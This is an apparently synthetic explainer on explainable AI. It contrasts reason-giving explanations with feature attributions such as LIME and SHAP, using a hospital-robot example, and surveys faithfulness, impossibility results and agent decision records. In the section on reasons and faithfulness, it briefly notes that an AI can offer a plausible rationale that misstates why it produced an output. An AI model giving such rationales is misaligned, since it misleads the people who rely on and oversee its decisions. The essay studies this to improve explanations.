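# Explainable AI that gives its reasons, infers purposes and explains to a particular audience

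## What it means to explain a decision by giving reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the engineers who debug the systems, the professionals who act on the outputs, and the members of the public affected by the results. Most XAI tools measure how much each piece of input data contributed to a single decision. A smaller, older line of work tries to give reasons, which are what people usually want when they ask "why?" It explains what the decider was trying to achieve, what it took to be true, and which options it rejected.

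For example, a hospital robot has to carry a sample to the laboratory. The main corridor usually takes 4 minutes and the service corridor takes 6. Today a locked door on the main corridor adds a 5-minute wait, which brings that route to 9 minutes. The robot takes the service corridor. A nurse sees it going the long way round and asks why.

The robot could answer with a list of scores, one for each input to its route planner. With made-up numbers, the scores might be +0.7 for the state of the main-corridor door, −0.2 for the length of the service corridor and 0.0 for the battery charge. Researchers call this method feature attribution. The nurse can tell from the list that the door mattered most, but not that the robot was trying to arrive quickly or that it compared 6 minutes with 9.

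The robot could instead give its reasons: it had to reach the laboratory as soon as possible, it picks the route with the shortest total time, and the service corridor takes 6 minutes, while the main corridor would have taken 9 because of the locked door. The nurse already knows both corridors and knows that the robot takes the fastest route, so the robot could tell her only that the door on the main corridor is locked. The technician who locked the door needs to know how long the wait there is. If he thinks it is only a minute, he will estimate 5 minutes for the main route and conclude that the planner is faulty.

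Hospitals already face the same gap, with more at stake. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends a change of medication dose and supports it with scores such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A clinician wants to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient, and the scores don't explain that. The paper's evidence is modest, consisting of interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and design mock-ups rather than a working system. But the arithmetic of the robot's route shows the same gap and doesn't depend on interviews.

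### Normative and motivating reasons

The word "reason" has two senses that are easily confused. One is the normative reason, a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. Some designers build normative reasons directly into a system. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture that derives its guidance from what the system currently observes and a general theory of reasons, in which harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport.

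A motivating reason is a consideration that the decider relied on, whether or not it was true or good. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who eats spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. This person has a motivating reason even though, according to the paper, spinach is not a good source of iron.

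The same fact can be both a normative reason for a decision and the reason that motivated it. In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity. The reduction in obesity is a normative reason for the tax, and it may also be what motivated her. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she then talks to the press about child obesity, she may misstate why she made the decision even if everything she says about the tax is true. An AI system can likewise give a good argument for its output that misstates why it produced that output.

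Suppose someone unlocked the door a minute before the robot set off, but the robot's map still showed it as locked. The robot's motivating reason is still that the door is locked, but this is no longer true. Philosophers disagree about whether anything then favoured the detour. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a man who is about to drink a glass of petrol that he reasonably takes for gin and tonic. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that his reasonable belief gives him one. On either view, an honest explanation of why the robot took the detour has to mention a locked door.

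Some philosophers also treat explanatory reasons as a separate kind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives an example in which John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. The betrayal motivated John, while the fact that he knew about it explains the punch. The book also discusses which of these two kinds of reason AI explanations should be modelled on. For the robot, the explanation could be "the door is locked" or "my map has the door marked as locked". The second is safer when the map may be wrong, and an engineer looking for a fault would want it.

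Baum and colleagues favor motivating reasons, because systems make mistakes and the person in charge needs to catch them. They use the term functionally, for information that plays a certain role in producing the output, which leaves open whether machines can have reasons in any fuller sense. Their recurring example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose software leaves an applicant off the shortlist even though he had put her in his top three. Without the software's reasons, Herbert cannot tell whether its output reflects something he missed or a bias, so his decision is arbitrary either way. With them, he can see whether the software used different facts from his, such as a different figure for her work experience, or gave the same facts different weight.

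The nurse can sort out her disagreement with the robot in the same way. She may know that the door is open again, or she may accept both travel times but object that the service corridor is too warm for the sample, a factor the planner did not include.

### Faithful, plausible, post-hoc and contrastive

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and warn that researchers often blur it. Their clearest case is a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. If the robot had such a component, trained on the remarks of hospital porters, it might tell the nurse that the main corridor was crowded. She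 would probably believe it, but nothing in the component's training ties its sentences to the route planner.

That explanation is also post-hoc, meaning that a process that did not make the decision constructed it afterwards. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful. For example, an engineer who reads the planner's code and the morning's map may reconstruct the comparison of 6 with 9 exactly. But whoever builds the explaining process can tune it to please people. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) recounts the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's 2018 warning that an explanation optimised to convince people may hide a flawed decision process.

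An explanation can help its users without being faithful, that is, without accurately reporting how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about a tool that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model. The tool instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, yet every highlight is false as a report of what the model relied on. Human ratings cannot establish faithfulness either, because raters who could see how the model decided would not need the explanation.

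Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that for everyday use, an explanation that the user will understand and accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. Their example is a service robot that someone asks why it went the long way around a building. They require explanations to be faithful to the real decision process only for forensic and compliance work. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is stricter and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem in itself.

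The hospital case supports the stricter view. A nurse who is told that the main corridor was crowded will expect the robot to use it again at a quiet hour, and will be wrong for as long as the door stays locked. Users base predictions on everyday explanations and, as Sheh and Monteath concede, usually cannot tell a made-up explanation from a real one.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, and they call instead for measures of when one is faithful enough to use. Such measures remain disputed. Researchers cannot observe a language model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and the results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

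"Contrastive" describes the question more than the answer. A contrastive question asks "why this rather than that?", and the second half determines which reasons are relevant. If someone asks why the robot took the service corridor rather than the main one, it should mention the door. If they ask why it set off now rather than after the door opened, it should mention the urgency of the sample. People often leave the second half unsaid, so the explainer has to guess it.

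Saying what would have changed a decision does not always answer a contrastive question. In a variant of Herbert's case, the applicant's mother bribed Yale to admit her daughter, and the software explains that it would have recommended the applicant if there had been no bribe. Herbert still cannot tell whether the software counted the bribe against the applicant's character or only stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. He may agree with one of these judgments and reject the other.

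### What it takes to hold a rationale

A rationale is the aim, beliefs, options and criterion that led a system to a decision, in a form that the system can report. No single source fully defines what it takes to hold one, so this working definition combines parts from several. A system holds a rationale for a decision if the reasons were present when it decided and affected the decision, if they include the aim and the rejected options, and if it can retrieve them to answer questions.

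The requirement that reasons be present in the system when it decides comes from Sheh and Monteath. They contrast post-hoc rationalisation with introspective explanation, which draws on the process that produced the decision. The robot meets this requirement if its planner had the two travel times in memory when it chose, whereas a program that later guesses the robot's reasons from a recording of its path fails to meet it.

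Baum and colleagues hold that reasons must make a difference, so an explanation should refer to information that actually contributed to the output and not to confabulations. This is easy to check for the robot by changing or deleting a fact and seeing whether the route changes. The main corridor takes 4 minutes plus the wait, so the service corridor is faster whenever the wait is longer than 2 minutes. If the wait drops from 5 minutes to 1, the robot should change its route. If the robot's memory also records that the service corridor has a smoother floor, but deleting that fact never changes a route, then the floor was not among its reasons, however sensible it would sound. This check can miss reasons when several of them favor the same choice. If the main corridor has two locked doors, each adding 5 minutes, removing either one leaves that route at 9 minutes and the choice unchanged, even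 though the doors together decided it.

The rationale should include the robot's goal, because a locked door is a reason for a detour only if that goal is to arrive soon. If the robot were inspecting doors, the locked door would be a reason to go straight to it. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) treats goals and beliefs as central to what it calls a disposition explanation, and cites agents that log their beliefs and goals alongside the actions that followed. The rationale must also include the rejected options, or the system cannot answer "why not the main corridor?"

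Retrieving the reasons for a decision requires more than exposing a program's internal state. Sheh and Monteath observe that any computer program can print out its entire memory at every step, but this wouldn't help anyone understand its decisions. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) argue in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* that even readable rules show how a system reached its output but not why, and that users left to work out the reasoning themselves may each arrive at a different explanation. They want the system to supply the line of reasoning.

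Many current systems fall short of this definition. Baum and colleagues note that a neural network may have no reasoning process to report, or may have one that nobody can access or that people could not follow. They propose building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs and reading the reasons off that. Under the working definition, those reasons belong to the simpler system, and applying them to the original is a post-hoc explanation that somebody still has to test. A system that keeps a log of its reasons needs testing too, since Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other.

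### Three abilities and how they depend on each other

This kind of explanation requires three abilities: holding reasons, inferring purposes and explaining to an audience. Inferring purposes means working out what people are trying to achieve from what they do or ask. Explaining to an audience means choosing what to tell a particular person based on what they already know.

A system that holds no reasons for its decisions can still give an audience explanations, but they will be merely plausible. If it has reasons but gives them without adapting to its audience, it produces a complete log that nobody reads. Baum and colleagues note that which reasons are worth mentioning depends partly on the aims and background knowledge of the person asking, so they suggest an explanation that the person can question further.

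A system has to infer purposes to explain what others do, and its own decisions often depend on such inferences. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down because a pedestrian seems intent on crossing. The car's reason for slowing includes a guess about the pedestrian's purpose, so a faithful explanation has to include that guess.

The same ability lets the system work out what a questioner wants to know. When the nurse asks "why are you going that way?", she may be worried that the sample will be late, suspect that the robot is broken, or want to know whether to avoid the main corridor herself. Answering "I will be there in 6 minutes" addresses the worry about lateness but doesn't help her decide whether to avoid the corridor.

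Dazeley and colleagues arrange explanations in levels that roughly match this division, borrowing from the study of animal behaviour. A monkey may raise the alarm at a snake by reflex, move through the trees because it wants fruit, or see a keeper with a bucket and conclude that he means to feed it. Explanations of AI behaviour can likewise cover only the inputs, or also include the system's own goals and beliefs, or also include its beliefs about the minds of others. The scheme is a proposal and not an experimental finding. In it, the upper levels depend on the lower ones, so a car that misreads its camera cannot give a sound account of what a pedestrian wanted.

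### From rule traces to feature scores

The earliest programs that explained their decisions already contained something like reasons. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan worked on at Stanford University, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying hand-written if-then rules. When a doctor asked why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the relevant rules. A robot built this way would tell the nurse, "if the main door is locked, take the service corridor", which accurately reports the rule but omits the reason for it. In the 1980s, William Swartout built XPLAIN, which addressed this problem by recording the principles behind its rules. He and Johanna Moore later called for explanations that were both faithful to what the program did and understandable to the reader.

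Machine learning then largely replaced hand-written rules, which removed the trace that a program could replay. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour on similar inputs. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input features. DARPA, the United States defence research agency, put 75 million dollars into twelve explainable-AI research programmes. By 2021 Dazeley and colleagues judged that the vast majority of applications gave only narrow explanations of how one decision followed from one set of data. Large language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose and adapt them to the reader, but Meske and colleagues still describe current explanation tools as typically showing clinicians feature scores.

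## What a feature attribution computes and what it leaves out

LIME and SHAP both explain a single output by giving each input a number, but they compute that number differently. A much simplified version of the hospital robot's planner, with only two inputs, shows how each works.

Suppose the planner gives the service corridor a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the door on the main corridor is locked and whether the sample is urgent. Under Rule 1, the score is 1 if both facts hold and 0 otherwise. Under Rule 2, each fact that holds adds 0.5.

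| Facts that hold | Score under Rule 1 | Score under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Door locked only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sample urgent only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Today the door is locked and the sample is urgent, so the service corridor scores 1 under either rule.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

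1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts are present, using only a small number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

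LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). The first term measures how badly *g* matches the real model *f* on the copies, with each copy weighted by its similarity π to the original. The second term penalises *g* for being complicated.

The robot's planner has four possible copies, which are the four rows of the table. If all four have the same weight, the best linear fit gives each fact 0.5 under both rules. Suppose instead that a copy with one fact removed counts half as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a quarter as much. Rule 2 still gives each fact 0.5, because it is already linear, but Rule 1 now gives each fact about 0.67. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of weights. Neither value is accurate for Rule 1, because unlocking the door would lower the real score by 1.

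Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge this kind of failure. If a model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear fit matches the model's outputs on the copies and showing the user the result. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of image patches will reveal that.

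"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words from any review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME found more than 90% of those words. But the classifiers were decision trees and logistic regressions, which are much simpler than the models that most need explaining.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts with no features known, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The order can matter, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

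$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a group of features that does not include feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change that feature *i* makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

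Two features can be added in only two orders, and each order counts for half. Here the baseline, in which no feature is known, is an open door and a sample that is not urgent. Under Rule 1, adding the locked door first changes nothing, while adding it after the urgency raises the score from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5. Under Rule 2, the locked door adds 0.5 in either order, so the average is also 0.5. The same arithmetic gives urgency 0.5 under both rules.

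Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores and the baseline output add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input gets zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall (consistency). LIME with equal weights lacks the first property on Rule 1, where its fitted model predicts 0.75 and the actual output is 1. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values, and the version based on them is called Kernel SHAP.

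The proof doesn't define what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output over other data, given the features that are known. This choice can greatly change the scores. Suppose the door is locked on 20% of trips, half of all samples are urgent, and the two are unrelated. With these averages as the baseline, the scores for Rule 1 are 0.6 for the door and 0.3 for urgency. The rule treats the two facts identically, but the door gets twice the credit because locked doors are rarer than urgent samples.

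*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method in this family rests on some such choice, and that anyone who publishes the scores should publish the assumptions with them. The time needed to compute the scores forces further choices. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method stays fast as features are added. Decision trees are an exception, with a fast exact algorithm for one way of handling unknown features. For other models, people usually estimate the values.

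### Why the scores don't answer "what if" questions

With the all-absent baseline, SHAP gives the locked door and the urgency 0.5 each under both rules. If someone unlocks the door, the service corridor's score drops to 0 under Rule 1 and to 0.5 under Rule 2. A robot that takes the service corridor whenever its score is above 0.4 would then change its route under Rule 1 but not under Rule 2. If a nurse asks "would you still go this way if the door were unlocked?", the correct answer is no under Rule 1 and yes under Rule 2, but the attributions are the same under both.

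The door gets the same score, 0.5, under both rules because the score is an average, of 0 and 1 under Rule 1 and of 0.5 and 0.5 under Rule 2. The nurse is asking only about the change when the sample is urgent, which is 1 under Rule 1 and 0.5 under Rule 2, and that can't be recovered from the average. Running the planner again with the door open would answer her question.

A different baseline would separate these two rules, since the averages above give 0.4 and 0.25 under Rule 2 instead of 0.6 and 0.3. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem in general. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up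 a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients sums a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

The theorem concerns a user who has only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near one input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval. Any test she applies to the scores has a specificity (how reliably it indicates "raise" when that is true) and a sensitivity (how reliably it indicates "lower" when that is true). In the worst case over possible models, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity, so the test does no better than a coin toss. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen score, by adjusting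 the model's behaviour far from her. So a model in which a higher income helps her and one in which it hurts her can give income the same score.

This result holds only if the inputs vary continuously around the case in question, the baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood, and the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with a simple shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The theorem also doesn't cover the robot's two facts, because they are yes-or-no rather than continuous, but the robot's attributions fail for a similar reason: they also reflect situations that the nurse isn't asking about.

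We also can't infer much from a worst case about how often ordinary models mislead people. To find out, Bilodeau and his co-authors trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing.

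An alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This result assumes a known limit on how sharply the output can change.

One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and show that together these requirements bring any well-behaved method close to the same simple formula when the model is nearly linear. They start instead with models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, and build scores for complex models from these. Suppose each of the robot's facts is represented by a number between 0 and 1, and counts as present when that number is above one half.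 One version of their construction then gives each fact 0.5 under Rule 1 and 0.75 under Rule 2, so the scores distinguish the two rules. However, the scores under Rule 2 add up to 1.5 when the output is only 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a method without completeness, but someone still has to show that the method's scores answer the user's question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that it puts every pair of features in order. If "door locked" and "corridor closed on the map" nearly always occur together, two equally accurate planners may rely on different ones, and a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one planner. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley values can break a consistency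 requirement when one feature is largely a copy of another. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SHAP's popularity keeps growing and constructs models with as few as two inputs whose exact SHAP scores are misleading, which shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

### Explanations that ignore the model, and methods that disagree

The robot's scores at least depend on its planner. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They found that some widely used methods produce maps that barely depend on the network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled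 labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however badly the researchers damaged the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using the network. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores changed completely after much of the network had been randomised, but a bird was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye would have thought the explanation was intact.

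A method that fails these tests cannot help to debug a network, but whether it fails depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, as did the plain gradient. A method that passes can still be wrong about what the network relied on, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the network.

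Methods that do respond to the model often contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. On a neural network trained to predict reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had almost no correlation pixel by pixel.

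In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For Rule 1, LIME's 0.67 and SHAP's 0.5 are both correct results of their own procedures, but it would be a mistake to treat either as the only measure of the door's importance.

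*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. With equal weights, LIME agrees exactly with SHAP on both of the robot's rules, and neither method would help the nurse.

### Herbert and April

A hiring case from Baum and colleagues shows what is at stake when a person has to act on a system's advice. The software leaves April, one of Herbert's top three applicants, off its shortlist. April has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy organisation has certified the software as reliable, so he has to take its advice seriously.

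The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so he risks discriminating against April if he follows its advice and harming his company if he overrules it. The paper argues that he cannot be fully responsible for his choice, since people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing.

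According to the paper, Herbert can sometimes settle a disagreement with the software by going with whichever of them has the better track record, but the records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish who has been right about past applicants. Such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because the software is only useful to Herbert if it sometimes changes his mind, and that can only happen when the two disagree.

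A feature attribution for Herbert might list −0.2 for the Yale degree, −0.1 for the foreign language and −0.1 for the work abroad (the numbers are made up). He would learn which facts lowered April's rank, but he would probably find the list baffling, because each fact looks like a point in her favour. The facts count against her only in combination, as a sign that she may leave, and separate scores don't show that. A biased system that used a Yale degree and a foreign language as stand-ins for something else could produce the same list.

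### The part of a rationale that an attribution supplies

Still, the attribution gives Herbert part of a rationale. On Baum and colleagues' functional account of motivating reasons, a faithful attribution already identifies some of the system's reasons. They suggest LIME as a starting point. If LIME highlights a giraffe's long neck in a picture, one can take "the animal has a long neck" as the reason for the label "giraffe".

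This would be enough to settle some disagreements. If April's work experience has a large negative score, Herbert can look up the figure the software used and may find that it was two years, although her CV lists eight.

First, the attribution leaves out the role each fact played. Baum and colleagues want an explanation to state which facts counted for or against the decision, how strongly, and which ones only strengthened, weakened or cancelled other reasons. Under the robot's Rule 1, the locked door is a reason for using the service corridor only if the sample is urgent, while under Rule 2 the locked door and the urgency are separate reasons for using it. Sheh and Monteath similarly distinguish explanations that only identify the attributes a system used, such as importance scores and saliency maps, from those that also show how it used them, such as decision trees and chains of rules.

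The attribution also omits the aim and the rejected options, so the nurse can't tell why a locked door counts in favour of the service corridor. The designers may have wanted to avoid the wait, or to keep waiting robots from blocking hospital beds, and the door could get a score of 0.5 either way. Language models can turn SHAP scores into fluent sentences, but a sentence that gave saving time as the reason would be a guess unless the model had some other source for it.

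### When an attribution is enough

An engineer looking for a fault often needs only a list of influential inputs, which can show her whether the model is using something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and his co-authors tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. People could recognize this mistake without knowing the purpose behind the classifier's predictions. When crowd workers with no training in machine learning deleted the words that looked irrelevant, the retrained classifiers did better on religious and atheist websites that weren't in the training data.

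In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students some of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.

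These successes can be reconciled with the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who also tested whether attributions reveal that a model is sensitive to a feature. An engineer can treat a high score as a lead and check it by deleting the word or covering the snow and running the model again, so a false lead wastes only a few minutes.

A low score is more dangerous than a high one, because it gives her no reason to check. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe in general, so an attribution can be enough to make someone suspect an input but not to rule it out.

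Herbert could use an attribution in the same way. If the software gives a lot of weight to April's postcode, he may recall that the neighbourhood is predominantly Black. He still wouldn't know that the software discriminates, but he would know to check whether it ranks otherwise similar applicants differently.

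## Recording an agent's reasons as it decides

Some AI systems plan what to do by starting from an explicit goal, working out possible courses of action and comparing them. Such a planner already contains the goal and the rejected options, which a feature attribution leaves out. Its designers can make it save both when it decides, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) use "explainable agency" to mean the ability to explain one's own decisions. They have in mind a robot that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no help, then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They expect this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, as a recommendation service might.

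They list four abilities that such a robot needs. It should be able to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives, why it preferred one and what it expected from each. It should be able to report what it did at different levels of detail, from "I delivered the sample" down to "I turned left at the lift". When events depart from the plan, it should be able to explain what went differently and how it adapted. It should put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

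Three components are meant to supply these abilities. The first is a way to represent corridors and doors, and also choices and the criteria behind them. The second is an episodic memory, which stores what the robot considered, what it did, its reasons and what went wrong. The third is a retrieval process that interprets a question, finds the relevant episode and answers in understandable words. In 2017 Langley and his co-authors knew of no system with all four abilities. Agents built for military simulations in 1994 and 2004 had recorded their decisions and could answer questions about them. But Langley (2019) points out in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that they did not state why one activity was preferable to another.

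### The robot's decision record

The memory might hold the following record of the hospital robot's trip to the laboratory. The trolley is a new complication that tests whether the robot can explain a departure from its plan.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Route to the laboratory, made at 10:02 |
| Goal | Deliver the sample as soon as possible |
| Beliefs | Main corridor takes 4 minutes; service corridor takes 6; main door locked, which adds a 5-minute wait (source: door system, 10:01) |
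| Options | Main corridor, 9 minutes; service corridor, 6 minutes |
| Criterion | Shortest total time |
| Choice | Service corridor |
| Expected result | Arrive at 10:08 |
| Departure from plan | 10:04, trolley blocks the service corridor for about 1 minute; waiting means 5 more minutes, turning back means 11; chose to wait |
| Actual result | Arrived at 10:09 |

If the nurse asks "why did you arrive later than you said?", the robot can answer from the departure field, which records that a trolley blocked the way for a minute and that turning back would have taken longer. If the technician says he had already unlocked the door and asks "why did you think it was locked?", the robot can name the door system and the time of its report. He then knows to look for a delay in that system and doesn't need to check the planner.

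The record doesn't store an answer to "What would you have done if the wait had been only 1 minute?", but it contains everything the planner needs to work one out. With a 1-minute wait, the main corridor is the faster route, so the robot would have used it. The planner can work this out only because the record includes the robot's criterion as well as the facts and its final choice.

A robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day also has to find the one the nurse is asking about. Langley therefore wants its memory indexed to suit later questions, and he wants answers to include only the detail needed to convey the reasons. He rules out plausible stories made up afterwards to explain a process that nobody can interpret. He thinks an agent's decision process should be transparent from the start, which excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets.

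### Belief-desire-intention agents

The best-developed way of building such a system is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers write its plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold and a series of steps. When an event occurs, the agent finds the triggered plans whose conditions match its beliefs, selects one and follows it until new information triggers another. A log of this process records the event, the agent's beliefs at the time, the available plans and the one selected.

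*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for answering questions from such a log. The algorithm uses a goal-plan tree, which has a goal at the top, the ways of achieving it on the branches and single actions at the ends. In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or pay for good coffee at a shop. Today Ann is out and the agent has money. It picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee.

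To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm collects three types of factor:

1. **Desires.** It takes the goals that lie above X in the tree. It skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. **Beliefs.** It takes the conditions that made X possible, except those that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. It adds the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
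3. **Valuings.** Where another option was available and the agent didn't take it, it adds that the agent preferred the one it took.

This produces six factors for the question "Why did you get your own card?" The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

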